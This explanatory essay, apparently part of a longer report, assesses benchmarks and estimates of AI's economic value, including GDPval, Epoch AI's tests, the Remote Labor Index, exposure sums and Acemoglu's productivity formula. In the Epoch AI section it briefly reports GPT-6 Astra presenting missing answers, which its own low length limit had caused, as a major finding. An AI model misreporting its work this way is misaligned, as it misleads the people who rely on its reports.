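The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), reports that leading models can complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It adds that these figures cover only the time the model runs and the price of running it, not the human work of checking the output, asking for another attempt and fitting the result into the business.

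Patwardhan and colleagues estimate part of what is missing. A professional takes 404 minutes on the average public task, which costs $361 at median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, so it took about four and a half minutes and cost about 76 cents. But a professional needed 109 minutes to assess its work, at a cost of $86. If the work isn't good enough, the professional then has to do the task after all. With w as the chance that it is good enough, the expected time is:

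AI's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

For GPT-5 this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes.

| How the task gets done | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 404 minutes | $361 |
| GPT-5 alone, with no checking | 4.5 minutes | $0.76 |
| GPT-5, then a check, then a redo if necessary | 360 minutes | $307 |

With checking included, GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast as the professional and costs 15% less. The professional would have been better off working without GPT-4o, because its work was so rarely good enough that checking it took more time than it saved. On these figures, a model has to succeed about 28% of the time before it saves any time.

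Better models save time, but the time people spend checking results soon limits the gain. If a model succeeded 74% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the average task would take about 218 minutes, a little over half the time a professional needs alone. Even a perfect model would make the work only 3.6 times as fast if people still spent 109 minutes checking each result. To work close to 100 times as fast, they would have to stop checking almost entirely, which would be reckless for a diagnosis, though reasonable for a meeting agenda.

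The estimate is rough. It understates the benefit of using AI in some ways, since it assumes that a professional who rejects the AI's work starts again from nothing, although much of the rejected work was good enough to build on. It also leaves out the time people spend checking each other's work. Other simplifications make AI look more useful than it is. The estimate assumes that the reviewer always recognizes bad work, and it omits the costs of catastrophic mistakes and of integration, such as giving the AI safe access to a hospital's records.

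### What a self-contained task leaves out

GDPval's tasks come with everything the AI needs to know. If the task is to prepare a quote, for example, somebody has already decided that the client needs one, found the price list and written out what the quote should contain. These steps are often a large part of the actual job. The researchers tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The tasks also exclude communication between people, specialized company software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge.

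Brand and Burnham think the main limit of GDPval and the two similar benchmarks they reviewed is that the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask what the client meant or revise a draft after hearing objections. GDPval is also tidier than ordinary office work, since it gives the AI only the files it needs.

Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects to tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Its tasks take people about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the top score in February 2026 was only 30%. The clutter may partly explain the lower score. But the tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI, and an AI judge marks the answers against a list of required facts, so APEX-Agents and GDPval scores don't measure the same thing.

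Some GDPval tasks have become easier over time. About 5% of them assume a date that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A model with web access can now look up what happened, while the professional it is compared with had to forecast it. These tasks could add at most about five percentage points to a model's total, but the effect will grow as the test ages.

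Brand and Burnham also wonder whether graders judge the work as a paying customer would, or mostly by how it looks. The launch results give some reason for concern, since Claude Opus 4.1 came first largely because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. A client paying for an audit would probably care more about accuracy. The researchers later raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by telling it to check its formatting and having it pick the best of four attempts, changes that had little to do with whether it understood accounting or law.

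They conclude that progress on GDPval will probably go along with real usefulness, but that even a near-perfect score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, handing out tasks and checking results, as programmers had already begun to do. This fits the way OpenAI built the test. Each task begins after a professional has decided what needs doing and ends before anyone acts on the result, so GDPval doesn't measure the parts of the job that come before and after.

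### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task he gave it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine at first but had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. Alongside the results, he gave AI a 5% chance of managing the article task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

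The organization ran a larger test that autumn. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of new research. Six models got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

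*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements on average. A task would be safe to hand over only at 100%. This score can't be compared with GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval, which is the share of comparisons with professionals' work that the AI won or tied. An AI's report can beat a professional's if the professional's is also flawed, but somebody still has to fix a report that meets only 65% of an employer's requirements.

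Some of the failures were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a major finding about what the models could do. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

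A score of 65% can also mean that far less than 65% of the work is ready to hand over. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and the AI meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it almost never meets all 20. At 90% it does so about 12% of the time, and at 97% about 54%. The average score could therefore rise for years with little effect on employment, and then the last few points could make a great difference. In practice mistakes tend to cluster, so the change would be less abrupt. But Hong and colleagues also expect much more economic impact once AI meets the full standard on more tasks.

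The researchers dropped a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in as a twelfth task and received full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. Dropping it makes sense for an employer who wants to know what AI still can't do. But if evaluators keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score will understate how much of the original work AI has taken over.

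The models may also have been held to a stricter standard than people are. Employees get comments on their drafts, and Ho's earlier test allowed two rounds of feedback on the article, but in the autumn test the models had to get everything right on the first try, without help. Eleven tasks from one research organization are also a very small sample of the economy. Still, the test required the models to find the relevant background and choose how to approach a problem, both of which GDPval's tasks mostly provide.

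Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models she tested could do the work unaided to the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

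## The Remote Labor Index and the prices clients paid

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. It mostly uses jobs that clients have already paid freelancers to do, so each one has a price. The total for its 240 projects is about $144,000. Evaluators can add up the prices of the projects AI completes, whereas GDPval's headline score is only a win rate. But the prices are for human work, and clients won't keep paying them if AI can do the same work for a few dollars.

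### How the index works

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of their past work. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, any accompanying files and the finished product, and reported how long the job took and what it cost. The researchers collected 550 projects this way, rejected most of them, and added a few dozen from other sources.

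The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost about $600, but half of them cost $200 or less. In one project, a client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, the freelancer has to turn a scanned plan and some photos into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

These prices work out to roughly $21 an hour. GDPval uses US wages, which value its public tasks at about $54 an hour. The two tests cover different work, but the gap shows how much a dollar total can depend on the source of its prices. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average RLI project, which takes more than three working days.

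RLI leaves out physical work, teamwork, anything that requires talking to the client, and work that takes a long time to assess, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding them makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it lowers the score, as dropping the easy charting task did for Epoch AI. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and most of them produce visual or audio work, such as an animation or a piece of music.

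Three judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. It only has to be as good as the professional's, so small flaws are acceptable if the professional's work has similar ones. At launch, the judges needed only 11 minutes per comparison on average because the AI's mistakes were often obvious, with some videos lasting eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

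The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. A second check is more reassuring. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no work that the judges had wrongly rejected. With so few cases, though, they could only rule out an error rate above 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

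### Three measures of the same work

The automation rate is the share of projects for which the judges accept the AI's work. Dollars earned is the sum of the original prices of those projects. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set if clients use AI wherever it can do a project acceptably for less than a person, and pay people the original price for the rest:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(h_i, c_i) / Σ h_i

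Here h_i is what the professional charged for project i, and c_i is the lowest cost at which an AI completes it. If no AI can complete it, c_i is infinite and the client pays the professional.

Suppose two AI systems attempt five projects that originally cost $1,000 in total. System A is cheap to run, while system B is expensive but can do an animation that A can't:

| Project | Original price | System A | System B |
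|---|---|---|---|
| Sound effects for a game | $50 | Accepted, costs $5 | Rejected |
| Logo | $100 | Accepted, costs $5 | Rejected |
| Interactive chart | $150 | Accepted, costs $5 | Accepted, costs $100 |
| Product animation | $200 | Rejected | Accepted, costs $100 |
| Floor plan and pictures | $500 | Rejected | Rejected |
| **Automation rate** | | 60% | 40% |
| **Dollars earned** | | $300 | $350 |
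| **Autoflation** | | 28.5% | 15% |

A completes more projects, but B ranks higher on dollars earned because its projects are worth more in total at their original prices. A ranks higher on autoflation because it saves clients $285, compared with $150 for B. Mazeika and colleagues calculate autoflation for all AI systems together rather than for each system separately. A client who could use both A and B would pay $615 for the whole set, so autoflation would be 38.5%.

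The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses a different version, cost savings, which averages the percentage saved on each project. A's cost savings are 56%, about twice its autoflation, because saving $45 on sound effects counts as much as saving $450 on a floor plan would.

In the launch results, GPT-5 earned more than xAI's Grok 4 ($1,180 versus $858) despite a lower automation rate (1.7% versus 2.1%). These rates correspond to four and five projects, so a single project could change the order. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, led on both measures, with six projects worth $1,720. These made up 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value, because they were cheaper than average.

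### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By February 2026 the best score was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary of the report in *Import AI 464* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project out of 240. Fable 5 still led the Scale Labs leaderboard in late July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and of the newer Fable models that Epoch AI tested in the autumn.

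The testers had also made the conditions much more generous. According to Brand and Burnham, the first AI agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. A second AI agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

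Some of the rise in scores must come from these changes, but probably not most of it. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents but scored only about 4%. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though with three times the budget.

Even so, Fable 5 failed more than five out of six projects. Its ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work and says a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished.

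#### Long projects weren't harder

Across RLI, AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for the project. This differs from GDPval's launch results, in which AI did worse on longer tasks, and from software, where researchers often describe an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

The mix of projects could explain the difference. A skilled musician can write down a tune fairly quickly, but the AI models couldn't do it reliably. The models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes, though a person would need hours. Longer projects may still be harder for AI within one kind of work. But when the list includes both music and code, the time a project takes a person is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it.

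Price may be just as poor a guide to difficulty, since Brand and Burnham found that it tracks the hours freelancers reported. A $2,000 project may be expensive only because a person has to make hundreds of small adjustments by hand. The six projects Manus completed successfully cost less than average, but six are too few to show that AI generally fails at expensive projects.

#### An AI judge that was too lenient

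Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the AI judge's strictness until its results for four earlier models matched the human judges' overall acceptance rate of 3.3%. The AI judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, about 2.9 times the human judges' score of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, about 2.3 times their score of 8.3%.

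One of GPT-5.5's floor plan projects shows how this could happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents still struggle with 3D software. The AI judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help researchers decide which ones to test properly. But its judgments would have suggested an automation rate of nearly a fifth for Opus 4.8, when Opus 4.8 could do only a twelfth of the projects.

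### Paying for the failures

Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The formula counts what the client pays for AI work that is accepted, but when the AI fails, the formula counts only the professional's price.

At launch this hardly mattered for any single attempt, which cost an average of only $2.34. Even at a success rate of 2.5%, a client would have spent about $94 on AI for each accepted project. Fable 5 needs about six attempts per accepted project. If each attempt cost an average of $50, a third of its limit, the client would pay about $316 per accepted project, more than the original price of most projects in the index. The client would also have to check all six attempts and pay a professional to do the five that failed.

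Clients could avoid most of this waste if they knew in advance which projects AI could do. A client who gave Fable 5 only the projects it went on to complete would pay $50 for each. So AI could save clients a great deal of money without getting any better at the work, if people learned when to use it. Autoflation measures the savings available to a client who already knows which projects to give it.

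### What the old prices measure

Clark asks what will happen to online employment when the automation rate reaches 80%. For RLI, that would mean 192 projects. Suppose each has the average price of $600, AI does it at a cost of $50, and competition between AI companies pushes the price down to $50.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dollars earned, at the original prices | $115,200 |
| What clients pay for the AI's work | $9,600 |
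| What clients save | $105,600 |
| Autoflation | 73% |

The AI companies would take in $9,600, so "dollars earned" is a misleading name for the $115,200. That figure is closer to the income freelancers would lose if clients bought the same projects from AI. A company with no rival could keep most of the savings, as in the earlier profit example, but "dollars earned" would still be $115,200.

The original prices are therefore base-year weights, although they come from more than one year. Most of the projects with known dates are from the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues haven't adjusted the prices for inflation. They also relied on freelancers to report the prices accurately. These limitations matter little for comparing two AI systems on the same projects, but more for treating the total as the value of AI's work today.

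Old prices become even less reliable when AI produces more than people used to buy. Suppose ten clients used to pay $100 each for a logo, and a hundred clients buy one when the price falls to $5. Valuing the hundred logos at the old price gives $10,000, which is probably far too high because ninety of the clients weren't willing to pay $100. The new price gives $500, which is clearly too low because the original ten clients alone used to pay $1,000. RLI avoids this problem because it includes each project only once, but multiplying its prices by the number of logos AI now makes would probably overstate their value.

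Mazeika and colleagues argue that a fixed set of projects is still informative, because an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have general skills and, unlike the electronic calculator, could also do the jobs people moved to next. As with Davidson's 100% milestone, this argument is good for scores near the top of the scale but not for a score of 15.8%.

### What has happened to freelance work

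According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. More than half of RLI's projects are in that range.

Clients seem to have stopped posting many of these jobs instead of offering less for them. GigRadar (2026), which sells tools to Upwork freelancers, found that the number of jobs under $500 fell by 12.9% while their median price moved by only 28 cents. The $500 limit could hide some price cuts, because a job that used to cost $600 would join the group if its price fell to $450. But the pattern makes sense, because a client who makes a poster with ChatGPT doesn't need to hire anyone, even at a lower price.

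This makes it hard to update RLI's prices. An evaluator who looked up the current Upwork price of a $200 poster might find that it was still $200, because the only clients left were those who wanted a person to make it. The evaluator would then conclude that AI hadn't affected the value of posters, although many clients were now getting them for almost nothing.

Huxiu reports that in the first quarter of 2026, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% from a year earlier, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. Farm products, by contrast, took up a smaller share of spending as they became cheaper.

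The value of a freelancer's reputation may also be changing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the types of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT came out. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. An RLI price from 2021 may therefore include a premium for the freelancer's record that clients are now less willing to pay.

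#### The OpenAI and Upwork study

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, examines what clients ask for when a project involves AI. It finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work, that clients want AI in more kinds of work, and that AI-related projects combine a wider mix of tasks than before.

Both companies have a stake in the results. OpenAI sells AI that clients can use instead of a freelancer, and Upwork makes its money when clients hire one. They are also business partners. The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) explains that businesses can now look for freelancers and draft job posts inside ChatGPT. A finding that AI leads to bigger freelance projects suits both companies, which is a reason to look closely at what they compared, though not to dismiss the finding.

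The study compares AI-related job posts with other posts in the same month and the same narrow category of work, using price data through April 2026. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related projects, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher. In a separate sample of hourly contracts, freelancers on AI-related projects worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

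Together, the extra hours and the slightly higher rate would raise a client's bill by about 43%. That is close to the 52% difference in fixed budgets, although the figures come from different contracts. The most likely explanation for the larger budgets is that AI-related projects involve more work, while clients pay about the same per hour.

The study doesn't show that AI made any of these budgets larger. Companies with more money may be quicker to ask for AI, and the researchers describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The study also can't show whether freelancers as a group earn more, because clients who no longer need a freelancer don't post a job.

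But if projects are getting bigger, both RLI's projects and their prices are going out of date. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a software project that includes a prototype, a connection to the client's existing system, testing and documentation. An AI might well write the prototype for a few dollars. RLI excludes projects that require access to a client's live systems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether AI could connect the prototype to the client's system and get it working.

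## Adding up the wages of tasks that machines could do

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on real work, but GDPval has only 1,320 tasks and the Remote Labor Index only 240 projects. Researchers who want a figure for the whole economy usually rely on estimates instead of tests. They list the tasks in every job, estimate which ones a machine could do, and add up the pay or working hours for those tasks. The total measures exposure, which is how much work a machine could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses one for it.

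### The exposure sum

The method comes down to one formula:

V = Σ w_i e_i

Here w_i is what employers pay for task i in a year, and e_i is a rating from 0 (a machine can't help) to 1 (fully exposed). If employers pay $40 billion a year for a task with a rating of 0.5, the task adds $20 billion to V. Dividing V by total pay gives the exposed share of the economy's work.

The rating can measure different things, such as how much time AI saves or how often it succeeds. In a widely used set of ratings by the researcher Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if a language model, perhaps with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes. A person may still do the rest. In a January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic weighted tasks by how often Claude succeeded at them. A rating of 0.5 might mean that AI saves half the time on every attempt or that it succeeds on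 half of the attempts.

The pay for each task is also an estimate, because employers pay for whole jobs. Suppose a hospital pharmacist earns $120,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work. She spends 60% of her time packing medicines, 30% advising patients and 10% checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Suppose also that a machine can do only the packing.

| How to divide the salary | Pay for packing |
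|---|---|
| By time | $72,000 |
| Equally among the three tasks | $40,000 |
| By importance (packing 3, advice 4, checks 5) | $30,000 |
| By what an assistant would charge, at $20 an hour | $24,000 |

The same machine could do tasks that account for anywhere from 20% to 60% of one hospital employee's salary, depending on how the salary is divided among her tasks. Dividing it by time is the most common-sense method, but it gives the highest figure here because the hospital pays her mainly for knowledge she uses in a tenth of her hours.

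Adding tasks up one by one also assumes that each can be removed without affecting the others. If the hospital needs a pharmacist on duty all night in case of an emergency, a packing machine may save it no wages on the night shift. The sum also includes only tasks that people already do, so like any other fixed list, it leaves out new work.

### The Iceberg Index

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) apply the method to 151 million American workers in 923 occupations in *The Iceberg Index*. They collected descriptions of more than 13,000 AI tools from software directories and had a language model infer which skills each tool could perform, then had people review the results. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use existing tools to do the relevant tasks. The index weights each skill by its importance in the job, and each job by its pay and number of workers.

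The tasks that AI could do account for 11.7% of US wage value, or about $1.2 trillion a year, mostly in administrative, financial and professional work. For technology jobs alone, where people already use AI most, the figure is 2.2%, or $211 billion. Chopra and colleagues also estimate that AI can technically perform about 16% of the tasks in official classifications. If the 16% and 11.7% figures cover the same work, AI's share is larger when we count tasks than when we add up pay.

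The 2.2% figure for technology seems to include nearly everything these workers earn, not only their pay for the work that AI could do. It covers 1.9 million workers at about $111,000 each, which is roughly a full salary in those jobs.

The ratings are the weakest part of the index. They depend on descriptions of what each tool is for, and unlike in GDPval, nobody checked whether the work was good enough for an employer. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an upper bound because it assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others. Elsewhere they call it conservative, because it counts only products on the market and not everything the newest models can do. It also leaves out robots. Some of these errors raise the index and others lower it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

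Chopra and colleagues compared the index with real use of AI. They sorted states into three groups by exposure, then again by how much people there used Claude, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this comparison used only the technology figure, so it doesn't support the much larger estimate for office work.

The index includes no cost test, but Fortune (2025) reported that the 11.7% referred to work AI could do at a cost competitive with or lower than that of human labor.

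### What robots can do and what they can do cheaply

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rates how well today's robots can do the tasks in American jobs, and it includes a cost test that greatly changes the result. The study covers about 19,000 tasks in 900 occupations and weights them by working time and employment, according to a Korean news report, 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time, and robots can do about three-quarters of them, or 34% of all working time.

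This measure of ability is generous because it includes tasks that robots can do only on an assembly line designed for them, as well as tasks they can do in a tidy warehouse or on an open road. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed, while robots can do little of a nurse's or repairer's work even in carefully controlled conditions.

Weighting by hours also gives a higher figure than weighting by pay, because the exposed workers earn less than others. If the 34% of hours that robots could work paid $20 each and the rest paid $35, those hours would account for only 23% of total pay.

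Robots and language models can do or help with about 80% of working time. But robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of tasks, less than a hundredth of what they can do. Welding shows one reason. A robot with a camera can weld, but somebody also has to move heavy parts, climb ladders and inspect the result. Choi reports that also automating those surrounding tasks would cost about five times as much as paying a person. Packing is a better prospect, since robots can do 97% of the job.

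As robots get cheaper, the share of working time for which they are competitive would grow only slowly. If prices fell by another 20%, the share would be 0.8%. At the past rate of decline, about 3% a year, that would take seven years. Anthropic estimates that the share would take 40 years to reach 10%, by which time robots would cost about 70% less. This extrapolation is very sensitive to the rate of decline. If prices fell by 10% a year, they would drop by 70% in about 12 years.

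We can use these figures to see how much a definition of AGI depends on cost. If robots and language models don't overlap, language models account for about 46% of working time. The study's main findings don't say how much of that work they can do more cheaply than people, so the last two rows are assumptions:

| What counts | Robots | Language models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work they can do or help with | 34% | 46% | 80% |
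| Only cheaper work, if language models are always cheaper | 0.3% | 46% | 46% |
| Only cheaper work, if language models are cheaper half the time | 0.3% | 23% | 23% |

Machines can therefore do "most" work by a wide margin if only ability matters, but they fall short of that threshold if they must also be cheaper than people, even on the most favorable assumption about language models. Neither result shows whether machines meet OpenAI's charter definition, which requires them to outperform people, because a machine that can do a task may still do it badly.

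Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that price determines when firms switch to AI, however impressive its demonstrations are. This is a good reason to use cost when predicting what will happen to jobs, but a cost test also depends on wages. A robot that costs $30 an hour is too expensive to replace someone earning $20 an hour but cheaper than someone earning $40. If wages doubled, the robots' score would therefore rise even if their abilities hadn't changed. A test based on ability alone doesn't depend on wages, but for robots it could signal changes to jobs decades too early.

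Language models, too, can do far more than people use them for. By one measure that Anthropic reports, they could in theory do or speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while people's use of Claude covered 33%. Including other companies' models would raise the 33% figure.

The two indexes also differ on language models. The 46% is about four times the Iceberg Index's 11.7%, although both are supposed to measure what AI can do. Weighting by hours instead of pay can't explain the gap. The work robots could do is the badly paid part, so weighting by pay would probably raise the 46%. Most of the difference must come from how the researchers rated the work, so readers need to know what a rating required to interpret an exposure figure.

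### Wages replaced and value created

Even a perfect exposure sum would measure what people now earn from the work, not what the economy would gain by automating it. Suppose a company pays its clerks $1 million a year to process invoices, and AI can process the same invoices for $300,000. An exposure sum would count $1 million, but the AI company's revenue would be $300,000 and the clerks' employer would save $700,000.

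How much the economy gains depends on what the clerks do next. If they find other work worth $1 million a year, the economy has the same invoices plus $1 million of additional output, at a cost of $300,000 in computing, so it is $700,000 better off. If they never work again, the economy has only the same invoices and has used up $300,000 of computing. The company is still richer in that case, but its gain comes entirely from wages the clerks no longer receive.

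The Iceberg Index's $1.2 trillion is the total wages for tasks that AI could do, not a forecast of new wealth. If AI cut the cost of all that work by 27%, the saving would be $324 billion, or about 1% of US GDP.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The 27% comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the best-known attempt to turn exposure into an economic gain. The paper relies on Hulten's theorem (1978), which is closely related to the Domar aggregation that ParrotRobot described. Suppose an economy spends $1,000 on production, including $50 on tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper. It can now produce the same output for $990 and spend the other $10 on producing about 1% more. The productivity gain is the affected tasks' share of costs (5%) multiplied by the saving on them (20%).

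*AI Economics* (2026) writes the version for AI like this:

productivity gain ≈ exposed share of tasks × share of those worth automating × labor share × gain per task

Acemoglu's first version, from April 2024, used these figures for the following ten years:

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, weighted by pay | 19.9% | 19.9% of tasks |
| Part of those that firms could profitably automate | 23% | 4.6% of tasks |
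| Saving on labor in each task | 27% | |
| Labor's share of the cost of the task | 57% | Each task becomes 15.4% cheaper |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 4.6% × 15.4% | 0.71% |

The exposed share comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Thompson's group at MIT, and the 27% is the average from two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. Acemoglu then lowered the result to less than 0.55%. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the experiments mostly involved tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that AI may save less on work that depends heavily on context.

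A gain of 0.71% over ten years is about 0.07% a year, which is almost nothing. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an economics blog post, pointed out that many readers could mistake the ten-year figure for 0.71 percentage points a year, a rate the post considered plausible. That rate would add up to about 7% over the decade, ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

#### What has changed since 2024

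The estimate is now old, and at least three of its inputs look too low. Anthropic's figures imply that language models can help with about 46% of working time, compared with the 19.9% of tasks that Acemoglu used. The 23% was always doubtful for language models, because a company often has to build a separate vision system for each use, while one language model can do many kinds of work.

The saving per task has probably changed most. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and projects that better models will raise productivity per task by an average of 175% over the decade, so that a person gets 2.75 times as much done in an hour. Putting this into the formula gives a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's estimate.

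Much of that increase comes from how *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses the formula. A result of 20% is possible only if firms automate every exposed task, so the calculation drops Acemoglu's condition that automation has to be profitable. It also replaces a cost saving with a productivity gain. The two are nearly equal when they are small, but someone who works 2.75 times as fast is 175% more productive and saves only 64% of the time, and no saving can exceed 100%.

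| Version | Worth automating | Gain per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | 23% | 27% saving | 0.7% |
| With the larger saving | 23% | 64% saving | 1.7% |
| With every exposed task automated as well | 100% | 64% saving | 7.2% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 100% | 175% more output | 20% |

The last two rows differ only in what people do with the time they save. The figure is 7.2% if they produce the same number of reports and analyses and do something else with the extra hours, and 20% if they produce 2.75 times as many and each is worth as much as before. The 20% values the extra output at base-year weights, so it is probably too high, for the same reason that the old price of a logo is too high when AI makes a hundred of them. If we accept the projected gains, a figure between 2% and 7% is easier to defend, and most of that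 range comes from the condition about profitability.

The same condition makes robots almost irrelevant for now. They can do work that takes up 34% of working time, but if they are worth using for only 0.3% of tasks, the formula gives a gain of less than 0.3%, even if they cost nothing to use.

#### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and AGI would be a large one. If AI did every task in the economy for free, the saving on labor would be 100% and the formula would give a gain of 57%, the labor share. By contrast, in the textbook model that Cunningham uses, a sevenfold increase in labor makes output 3.7 times as large. Acemoglu's method is reasonable for what he used it to study, modest tools over ten years, but a low estimate from it isn't evidence that AGI would have a small effect.

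The formula is also limited to savings on existing tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, includes tasks that AI creates as well as those it automates, speeds up or leaves alone.

The most important omission is probably research. If AI helps a chemist find a better battery material, an exposure sum counts only the saving on the chemist's pay, which may be tiny compared with the value of better batteries. The true gain could therefore be many times larger than Acemoglu's estimate, but it is hard to say how many. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by the economist Charles Jones, who argues that steps in research that are hard to improve will limit the gain, as slow laboratory tests might for batteries. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

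## Dividing output between a worker and the AI the worker uses

Exposure sums sort tasks into work for machines and work for people, but in many offices a person and an AI write a report together, and the client pays once for the result. To add up what AI produces, we have to decide how much of that payment to credit to the AI, a problem known as attribution. Several reasonable methods exist, and their results can differ by a factor of 30 even in a simple case.

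### Four ways to credit the AI

Suppose an analyst working alone writes reports worth $40 an hour. An AI working alone writes reports worth $10 an hour, because it lacks information about what the clients need. Together they produce reports worth $100 an hour, since the analyst knows what to look for and the AI can read thousands of pages. The AI company charges $2 an hour.

We could credit the AI with $10, the value of what it produces alone. We could credit it with $60, because without it the analyst's output would fall from $100 to $40. Or we could credit it with $2, the fee somebody paid for its work.

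The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Suppose the contributors join one at a time. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds over every possible order. The AI adds $60 if it joins after the analyst and $10 if it joins first, so its share is $35.

AI's Shapley value = ½ × (100 − 40) + ½ × (10 − 0) = 35

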